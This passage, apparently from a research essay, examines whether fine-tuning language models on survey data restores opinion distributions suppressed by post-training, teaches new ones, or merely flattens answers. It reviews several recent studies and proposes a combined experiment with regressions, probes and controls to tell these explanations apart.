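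Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that such general lessons, or flattening, can account for most of a chat model's gain. Llama-3-8B's chat version kept 89% of its gain on new questions for the countries used in training, even when the prompt named a random wrong country. The same explanations could apply to Spectrum Tuning's gains on surveys outside its training data. Newly taught opinions can spread too, since training a model to favour one side on some topics can shift its answers on others.

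Suh and colleagues also report results for each of the 14 Pew surveys in OpinionQA, which give a rough idea of whether similarity to the training data matters. None of the training surveys was about guns, and on the gun survey the distance fell by 24 to 30% for the three smaller models, compared with 37 to 40% for OpinionQA as a whole. The training data did include a survey on Covid, scientists and religion, and on a survey about trust in science the distance fell by 54 to 67%. A larger gain on the topic closer to the training data fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches the models a new range of opinions.

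But the pattern doesn't hold for every survey. A survey on gender and leadership had a counterpart of the same name in the training data, yet it improved by only 31 to 39%. A survey on privacy also had a close counterpart and improved by only about 9% for two of the three models. The paper's survey-level figures for the largest model, Llama-3-70B, duplicate its group-level figures, apparently through a copying error. Fourteen surveys are too few to settle this, and each mixes questions close to the training data with others that aren't.

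### Comparing gains question by question

A better test would use each held-out question as a separate observation. Let E(q) be the Wasserstein distance between a model's answers to question q and the public's. The chat model's gain is then

G(q) = E_chat(q) − E_tuned(q)

and the researcher fits the regression

G(q) = b₀ + b₁B(q) + b₂S(q) + b₃F(q) + b₄E_chat(q) + error

where

- B(q) is how much closer the base model comes to the public than equal probabilities do;
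- S(q) is the similarity between the question and the nearest question in the training data;
- F(q) is the gain that the chat model makes when a single temperature, fitted on other questions, flattens its answers.

The starting error, E_chat(q), is included because a model can improve more on questions where it started with a larger error. S(q) can be measured with a method Suh and colleagues used to find duplicates between their training and test questions. They turned each question into a vector with an embedding model and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. A similarity of at least 0.87 picked out all the pairs with the same meaning.

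If the fine-tune restored the base model's opinions, gains should be largest where the base model did well, so b₁ should be positive and b₂ close to zero. If it taught new opinions, gains should be largest near the training questions, so b₂ should be positive and b₁ close to zero. If it only flattened the answers, F(q) should predict the gain by itself, and b₃ should be close to 1. Here are invented average gains for four kinds of question with the same starting error.

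| Held-out questions | Restoration | New learning | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model good, similar to training data | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Base model good, unlike training data | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Base model poor, similar to training data | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Base model poor, unlike training data | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The two middle rows matter most, and they may be hard to fill. Pollsters often ask about abortion and immigration, and people also write about them a great deal, so the topics a base model handles best are likely to be close to the training data too. If the correlation between B and S is 0.7, the standard errors of their coefficients are about 1.4 times what they would be if the two were uncorrelated. The researcher can avoid much of this problem by removing whole topics from the training data, including some on which the base model does well.

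Errors in the survey can also hide a real restoration. Suppose that, by chance, the respondents' answers to a question were more evenly spread than the public's. G would tend to rise, because the fine-tuned model spreads its answers more than the chat model does. But B would fall or stay level, because the respondents' answers would be closer to equal probabilities by at least as much as they were closer to the base model's answers. Such errors push b₁ down. Calculating B from a random half of the respondents and G from the other half keeps the same error from affecting both.

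A positive b₁ could also mean that the fine-tune taught the chat model to answer in line with what it can already state about the public's views. The chat model can probably state those views more accurately on topics that the base model handles well. Controlling for the accuracy of the chat model's stated percentages, measured before the fine-tune, would help to separate the two explanations.

Questions that the base model gets wrong provide a further check. If the fine-tune restores the base model's distribution, it should restore the mistakes too. On questions where the chat model was closer to the public than the base model was, the fine-tune should therefore make the answers worse. If the fine-tune instead teaches a new range of opinions, there is no reason to expect this. Running the regression again with distance from the base model's answers, instead of distance from the public's,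 would test for this.

OpinionQA's 500 questions should be enough to detect a moderate effect, although questions from the same survey are not independent, so the effective number is smaller. The base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B are both public, and Suh and colleagues have released their code, so a researcher could run this test without collecting new survey data.

### Events after the cutoff and invented issues

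A base model has no opinions to restore about a law passed after its pretraining data ends. An invented issue, such as a dispute over a bridge in a town that doesn't exist, is a stricter test, because no one has ever written about it. A gain on either kind of question shows how much a fine-tune can achieve through general rules and flattening. If the gain on familiar issues is no larger, there is little reason to think that the fine-tune restored opinions about them.

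A gain on questions about a new law can't come from restoring opinions about that law, but it could come from restoring broader attitudes. Someone who has never heard of the law can still guess that conservatives will dislike it if it raises taxes, and a base model may have learned the same association in pretraining. Post-training could suppress that association, and a fine-tune could bring it back. If post-training added the same tilt to all answers, removing it would also move the chat model towards the base model's distribution of answers, even on an invented question. The chat model's answers to an invented question therefore have to be compared with real people's answers to measure accuracy, and with the base model's answers to measure whether a tilt was removed.

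*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a design that could be adapted to test this. It compares simulated answers with yearly surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025, except 2020, which has no report. It includes GPT-3.5-turbo because that model's training data ends in 2021. A model that draws on pretraining should match the surveys less well for years after its cutoff, while one that follows a fixed pattern will give similar answers for every year. Running the comparison before and after a fine-tune would show whether the gain is also smaller for years after the cutoff.

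In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) went further by registering their predictions before any human answers existed. They used the Baltimore Area Survey, which polls residents of the city and the surrounding county every year. They gave OpenAI's chat model GPT-4.1 the demographic profile of each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, along with that person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. They also tested two fine-tuned versions of the model, one trained on the 2025 survey and one on the 2024 survey.

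They measured how well each model ranked the 22 questions, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match.

| Ranking of questions by | Original model | Fine-tuned on 2025 | Fine-tuned on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

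Fine-tuning improved the ranking of questions by variance but not by average answer, so it seems to have helped the model predict which questions divide people but not where opinion lies. Flattening all the answer distributions with one temperature would not obviously do this, because the model also has to learn which questions call for more spread. But a correlation estimated from only 22 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the rise from 0.31 to 0.44 could be chance. On political ideology, the two fine-tuned versions scored 0.11 and 0.54, which shows how unstable these figures are.

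The study rules out the model having memorised the answers, but it does not rule out restoration. Although the survey results were new, the questions were mostly about everyday matters such as local businesses, walking and opening windows, on which people had views long before 2026. OpenAI has also not released a base version of GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company can check whether the fine-tuned versions moved towards it. Bafna and colleagues' method would be more informative on an open model, with some questions about events after its training cutoff.

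### Survey results in the pretraining text

Published survey results may end up in pretraining data. A base model could then do well on a question because it has memorised the percentages, and a fine-tune could make them usable again in the chat model. This would look just like restoration in the regression, and in a sense it would be, but the fine-tune would have restored a published result instead of a range of opinion learned from many writers. The gain would not extend to issues that no one had polled.

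Researchers often can't tell whether this has happened, because companies don't disclose what their models trained on. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, on questions from a 2022 election survey. According to the paper, the data is unlikely to have included results broken down by demographic group, but this can't be ruled out. The GSS carries at least as much risk, since it has repeated many of its questions for decades, and a model that memorized answers from earlier years could do well on the 2022 ones.

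*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) checks four models' predictions for signs of memorisation. The models answered questions from a global climate survey after its results had become public in early 2024. The paper tests for memorisation by removing or altering information in the prompt, on the reasoning that a model that had memorised the results would give almost exact figures for each country. Exact figures would be strong evidence of memorisation, but their absence is weaker evidence against it, because a model might have memorised the results only roughly. GPT-4o mini has a stated training cutoff before the results came out, and the other three models have later cutoffs. If those three were more accurate than GPT-4o mini on this survey but not on comparable unpublished surveys, memorisation would be the likely reason.

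When testing for restoration, the researcher can check the base model for memorised survey results before any fine-tuning. They can give it the survey's name and year and the wording of a question, and see whether it completes the published percentages. They can also compare its accuracy on the original question with its accuracy on a rewording that would not change people's answers. If the model reproduces the published figures for a question, or does much worse after the rewording, the researcher should leave that question out of the regression or analyse it separately.

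## Checking the tests on models whose history is known

Every test so far is a way to infer a chat model's past from its present behaviour, and outsiders can't check the answer for a released model. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), for example, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at holding back unrequested advice, but that a single instruction brought the restraint back. The paper concludes that GPT-5 had the ability but didn't use it by default. It doesn't claim that training suppressed the ability, because testing that would require access to OpenAI's training process.

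Open models are easier to study because anyone can compare the base and chat versions, but nobody knows in advance whether the chat version still contains the range of opinions it no longer shows. Researchers can validate the tests by training some models that had an ability and lost it, and others that never had it, then checking whether the tests distinguish the two groups.

### Counting letters and writing twists

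Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, did this with models small enough to control completely. In some experiments they used Tracr, which converts a hand-written program into the weights of a neural network. In others they trained a network of about 3 million parameters on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often the letter *a* appeared. They then fine-tuned the network to count *b* instead.

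In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could find the number of *b*s by counting the *a*s as before and adding one. Models that had rarely counted *b*s in pretraining did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. Jain and colleagues call the small added step a wrapper. It resembles the single tilt in the case for restoration, since both leave the original computation in place and shift its result by a fixed amount.

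The fine-tuned model still had the original skill. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count *a* and damaged the ability to count *b*. In most settings, a linear probe could also still recover the number of *a*s from the model's activations.

Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count *a* again and compared them with a control that had learned to count *b* but never *a*. Models that had practised both letters a good deal in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 training steps. The control needed 4,500 steps and learned to count *a* only at the higher of two learning rates. But models that had hardly practised *b* in pretraining took about 3,000 steps to recover. Without the control, a researcher could easily have mistaken this slow recovery for new learning.

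A second experiment used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues taught six models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them in different ways to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The control model's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The table gives the percentage of stories that a classifier judged to have a twist.

| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
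|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six that had learned twists | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| The two of them that started at 12% | 12% | 44–56% | 69–81% | 75–81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Four of the six models were still writing plenty of twists at the start, so the fair comparison is between the second and third rows. The two models that had stopped writing twists relearned them faster than the control learned them, but the difference was gone by 3,000 steps. The percentages look like counts out of 16 stories, which would give each a standard error of up to 12 points. The training losses are stronger evidence. In the models that had once learned twists, the loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

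These experiments may overstate how common wrappers are, because the letter-counting data included a shortcut by design. Without the shortcut, and at a high learning rate, fine-tuning changed which letters the Tracr model attended to. It is still an open question whether post-training on opinions is more like adding a wrapper or relearning the task.

### How long a suppressed ability lasts

The length of post-training probably matters too. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained networks on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable ways of writing each symbol, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the networks on strings that used only some of these forms, for example three out of six. The networks soon stopped producing the rest, but could still interpret the omitted forms in a prompt to predict what came next. This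 ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern.

The two kinds of forgetting also respond differently to the learning rate. The time it takes to suppress a behaviour is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time it takes to lose the underlying ability is inversely proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes suppression take 10 times as many steps and loss of the ability 100 times as many. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of ability to random noise in the updates, which gradually moves the weights away from their pretrained values. Explicitly pulling the weights back towards those values delayed or prevented the loss.

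Two chat models with equally narrow answers could therefore retain very different amounts of what pretraining taught them. A test that detects a suppressed range of opinions after brief post-training might find nothing after long post-training, either because it misses the range or because the range is gone. Slow learning also doesn't prove that an ability was never there. According to *DETER* (2026), models whose developers suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining needed more fine-tuning to acquire it than models whose developers had filtered out the medical text.

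### A prompt that failed and a fine-tune that worked

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, gives a useful example of how to tell whether an ability is lost or suppressed. Sheikh started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved about 95% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The LoRA corrections were trained on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, so they taught it no new mathematics. Sheikh trained one copy on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both still solved about 95% of the test problems. After 20 more updates on unrelated instructions at a high learning rate, the first copy solved 59.3% and the second 94.7%.

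Sheikh registered the rules for interpreting the recovery attempts before running them. The first attempt added the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped early, to make it continue. This recovered 41% of the first copy's extra loss. Since more than half remained, the reasoning counted as lost under the rule. The second attempt was more training on worked solutions. If five updates closed three-quarters of the gap between the copies, the reasoning would count as only suppressed. Five updates, or 160 examples, closed 98% of it. The same training barely changed the second copy, so the gain wasn't one that extra practice gives any model.

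The second result overturned the first, so a prompt that fails to bring out a range of opinions is weak evidence that a fine-tune would fail too.

Sheikh also trained the damaged copy on the base model's answers to everyday questions, which showed the format of reasoning before answering but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these answers also closed 98% of the gap, so the model had mainly lost the habit of reasoning. An opinion experiment needs the same kind of control. In Sheikh's experiment, however, some recovery was always possible in principle, because later updates could cancel the harmful part of the LoRA correction.

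### Training a model towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran the experiment closest to a calibration for opinions. They trained models to take one side of disagreements about values, measured what the models lost, and tried to bring it back.

Their main dataset, CDEval, has 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them. Each has two reasonable answers, which belong to opposite ends, or poles, of one of six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures:

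- deferring to authority or questioning it;
- individual choice or loyalty to the group;
- predictability or comfort with uncertainty;
- competitive success or care and quality of life;
- future rewards or present obligations and benefits;
- enjoyment or restraint.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They trained one copy of each model towards each pole of each dimension, which makes 12 runs per model. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work and family, two of the dataset's seven domains. They used supervised fine-tuning on all three models, with the answer at the chosen pole as the only correct one. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, and Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning from human-style preferences.

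They measured three things:

- the default, which is how often the model picks the trained pole when the prompt doesn't ask for either;
- steerability, the share of questions on which it follows both poles when told to, one at a time;
- recognition, the share of questions on which it can say which answer matches each pole.

Guessing would score 25% on steerability and recognition, because the model has to be right about both poles. A model that picks the same answer regardless of the instruction scores zero.

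Supervised fine-tuning moved the default to the trained pole on nearly all the test questions early in the first pass through the data. Steerability and recognition fell more gradually. DPO and reinforcement learning had similar effects, and in DPO steerability and recognition fell further when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. Under the weakest penalty in reinforcement learning, preferences split 75 to 25 pushed the default to 93%, about as far as unanimous preferences did, while a 55 to 45 split pushed it to 70%. Training thus turned a clear majority into near-unanimity, as the reweighting formula predicts when small differences in reward carry a lot of weight.

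Llama's default also reached 99% on work and family, which were absent from training. Dierking and colleagues had taught the models these preferences, sometimes against the side a model originally favoured, and the preferences spread almost completely to new topics. A gain on topics left out of training is therefore not enough to show restoration.

### What recognition training brought back

Dierking and colleagues then trained the 12 final Llama models only on recognition questions, which describe a pole and ask which answer fits it. The table gives the results on test questions and those of a smaller replication on Pew surveys. The starting defaults are 50% because each figure averages over runs towards opposite sides.

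| Test questions | Measure | Start | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDEval | Default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| | Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| | Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Pew, politics | Default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| | Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| | Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Pew, religion | Default | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| | Recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
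| | Steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |

On CDEval, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%. The default mostly stayed where the one-sided training had put it, at 92% or more in 10 of the 12 runs, but it dropped to 35% in one. The models also became steerable again when they wrote answers in their own words, although one wrote mostly unusable text.

The main text gives no figure for the "small number of updates" that the recovery took. The appendix lists 2,628 to 3,048 updates of one question each for the whole recognition training, twice the 1,314 to 1,524 that had narrowed the models. The final scores therefore reflect a good deal of training, even if most of the gain came early.

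We would expect a quick recovery if fine-tuning restored a lost ability, but the study has no control models that never had the ability, like those Jain and colleagues used. Without one, we can't tell how quickly a model would learn to match answers to a pole for the first time. The study also did only one training run per setting.

Another problem is that the recognition and steering prompts are similar. Both state a principle and ask for the answer that fits it best. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain in steerability may come from this similarity. The model could have learned simply to match its answer to the principle whenever the prompt states one. That would also explain why the default hardly moved, since the default prompt contains no principle.

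They found that when steering failed, the model usually also failed to recognise the matching answer. They suggest that it mostly couldn't tell which answer to give, and that refusal played a small part. But after the one-sided training, recognition was 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models must often have picked the same answer for both poles. This looks more like a habit of choosing the trained answer than a lack of knowledge. Their free-text results also suggest this. After 1,314 updates, Llama followed both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. But when it had to argue for the opposing pole in its own words, it still averaged 4.89 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement, down from 6.28 at the start.

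The link between recognition and steerability is even weaker in the Pew replication, which used 719 political questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree, and 97 religious questions that divide atheists and Protestants in the same way. On politics, the starting model was steerable on 46% of the test questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%, so it followed both sides on many questions where it failed to recognise them. During the one-sided training, recognition rose while steerability fell.

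Recognition training then took both scores well above where they had started, to 64% and 66%. A model can't regain more than it had, so at least part of this gain must be something the starting model couldn't readily do. That might be new learning, or it might be older knowledge that the starting model already had trouble using. The paper's "base model" is only the model before this training, and GPT-4.1 mini, at least, was already a chat model by then. (The religious results rest on just 50 test questions.)

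Dierking and colleagues' materials would allow a stricter test. A researcher could take the copy trained towards individualism, give it recognition training only on questions about uncertainty, and see whether it could again argue for loyalty to the group. The new training would contain nothing about individualism, so a recovery would mean that the model had kept what it needed to make those arguments.

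This recovery differs from the one survey researchers want, because the models regained the ability to take either side on request but their unprompted answers stayed almost as one-sided as before. A fine-tune can evidently restore that ability without restoring the range of unprompted answers, so an experiment on opinions should measure both.

### A combined experiment

None of these studies followed a model's whole distribution of opinions from the base model through narrowing and repair. The proposal below is to do this, trying the tests on models whose history is known before using them on a chat model. This requires an open base model, its chat version, and a survey that reports the answers of many groups.

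There are three kinds of starting model. The first two are the base model and its chat version. The third is the base model narrowed on purpose, in three versions:

- a sharpened version, trained to match the base model's own answers at a low temperature;
- a version with the same tilt on every question, for example towards the more cautious answer;
- a version with a different tilt on each topic.

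In the sharpened version, flattening and restoration are the same thing. In the second version, a correction learned on a few topics should repair all the others, while in the third it should do so only if the model still stores each topic's original answers. The narrowing should cover every topic, including those the later fine-tune leaves out, and it should update all the weights so that the repair can't simply cancel a LoRA correction. Repeating the narrowing with 10 and 100 times as many steps would show whether the slow forgetting that Luo and colleagues describe affects opinions.

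The researcher then fine-tunes a copy of each starting model on each of three targets: the base model's own distributions, the survey's, and those of a counterfactual survey that swaps answers between groups. Two more targets are controls. One gives every answer equal probability, and the other uses questions in the survey's layout that have one correct answer. Five starting models, five targets and five repeats make 125 small LoRA runs, not counting any longer narrowing. The repeats are worth running because results can vary widely. When Sheikh repeated the same design with new problems and training runs, the extra loss under one later stage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 percentage points.

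The order of work matters:

1. Choose the test questions, set aside whole topics, and remove any question whose published results the base model has memorised.
2. Narrow the base model and check that its answers are about as concentrated as the chat model's.
3. Record the stated percentages, probe results and steerability of every starting model, and fit a temperature for each on separate questions.
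4. Write down what result would count as restoration, new learning or flattening on each test.
5. Run the fine-tunes with identical settings, recording the loss on each example during the first pass.
6. Repeat the measurements on the training questions and on the topics left out.

The explanations make different predictions on a topic left out of training. In the earlier example of a 4-nat tilt, the base model and the survey both have 60% "agree" on a training question, and the narrowed model has 98.8%. All three explanations predict that the fine-tune returns this to 60%. On the left-out topic, the base model has 30% and the narrowed model has 95.9%. Suppose the survey has 80%. Restoration predicts 30%. A temperature of about 10.9, which brings the training question to 60%, would bring this one to 57%. New learning predicts a move towards 80%, but only if the model learned something from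 the survey that applies to the new topic.

The next table lists the predictions for every test. Unless otherwise noted, they are for a chat or narrowed model fine-tuned on the survey.

| Test | Restoration | New learning | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to training questions | Approach the base model's first, then the survey's | Move directly towards the survey's | Come no closer to either than one temperature would bring them |
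| Answers on topics left out | Match the base model's, including its mistakes | Move towards the survey's where a learned rule applies | Match the starting model's at a higher temperature |
| Speed on the three targets, after fitting temperatures | Fastest on the base model's own answers | No advantage for the base model's answers | No difference between equally varied targets |
| Excess description length, after fitting temperatures | Little more than the base model's, however many questions there are | Grows as questions with new answers are added | Close to zero |
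| Probe fitted to the base model | Finds the base model's answers before the fine-tune | Finds no trace of the survey's answers before; a new probe does afterwards | May succeed or fail, but the answers don't follow it |
| Question-level regression | The base model's accuracy predicts the gain | Similarity to the training questions predicts the gain | The effect of one temperature predicts the gain |
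| Change in the weights | Partly reverses the narrowing, more than the controls do | Reverses it no more than the controls do | Resembles the change from training on equal probabilities |
| Steerability, scored by the most probable answer | Returns to the base model's level | Can rise above the base model's level | Stays where it was |
| Training on equal probabilities instead | Gains less than training on the survey | Gains less than training on the survey | Gains as much |

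Some rows separate only two of the explanations. The speed test can give the same result for new learning and flattening, and the last row can't distinguish restoration from new learning. Answers on topics left out of the fine-tune are the most informative single test, if the base model, the survey and the flattened starting model differ widely on those topics.

### Reading mixed results

Real results will probably not all fall in one column. The first step is to check how each test did on the narrowed models, where the right verdict is known. Suppose the researcher narrowed a model with one shared tilt, and the fine-tune then repaired its other answers. If the probe fails on that model, a failed probe on the chat model is weak evidence. Any test that often gives the wrong verdict on the narrowed models should count for less on the chat model, however clear its result looks.

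To put a number on a mixture, the researcher can fit the fine-tuned model's answers on the left-out topics as a combination of the other distributions:

log p_tuned(y) = a log p_base(y) + b log p_survey(y) + c log p_start(y) + constant

Here p_start is the chat or narrowed model's distribution before the fine-tune, and each question has its own constant. Under pure restoration, a is near 1 and b and c are near 0. If new learning carries over completely, b is near 1 instead. Under flattening, a and b are near 0 and c is 1 divided by the temperature, or about 0.09 in the example above. A result such as a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 would suggest that the fine-tune mostly restored the old distribution and partly taught the new one. In the sharpened version, a and c can't be told apart because the logarithms of their distributions are proportional. Survey shares of zero need a small adjustment before their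 logarithms are taken.

An average can still hide differences between topics. If a is near 1 on taxes and b is near 1 on immigration, the fine-tune restored the model's lost range of opinions on taxes and taught it a new range on immigration. Reporting 0.5 for each would describe neither topic. The researcher should fit each topic separately wherever there are enough questions.

Some conflicts between tests have a likely explanation. If the model learns quickly but its answers on new topics still match the flattened starting model's, it learned quickly because the fine-tune was correcting its overconfidence. If a probe finds the base model's answers but the fine-tune doesn't bring them back, the information has survived and restoration is possible, but the fine-tune hasn't made the information usable. If the probe fails but the answers return to the base model's on topics left out of training,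 the answers are better evidence than the probe.

Suppose instead that the briefly narrowed models recover and the chat model doesn't. The versions narrowed for longer could help explain why. If they also fail to recover, long training has probably gradually erased the base model's opinions. If they recover, post-training must have done something to the chat model that the deliberate narrowing didn't imitate. This is quite possible, since post-training also changes a model's tone, format and willingness to answer. The version with a different tilt on each topic would also help. If the chat model, like that version, recovers on the topics in the fine-tuning data but hardly at all on others, a small fine-tune could repair its opinions only on the topics it covers.
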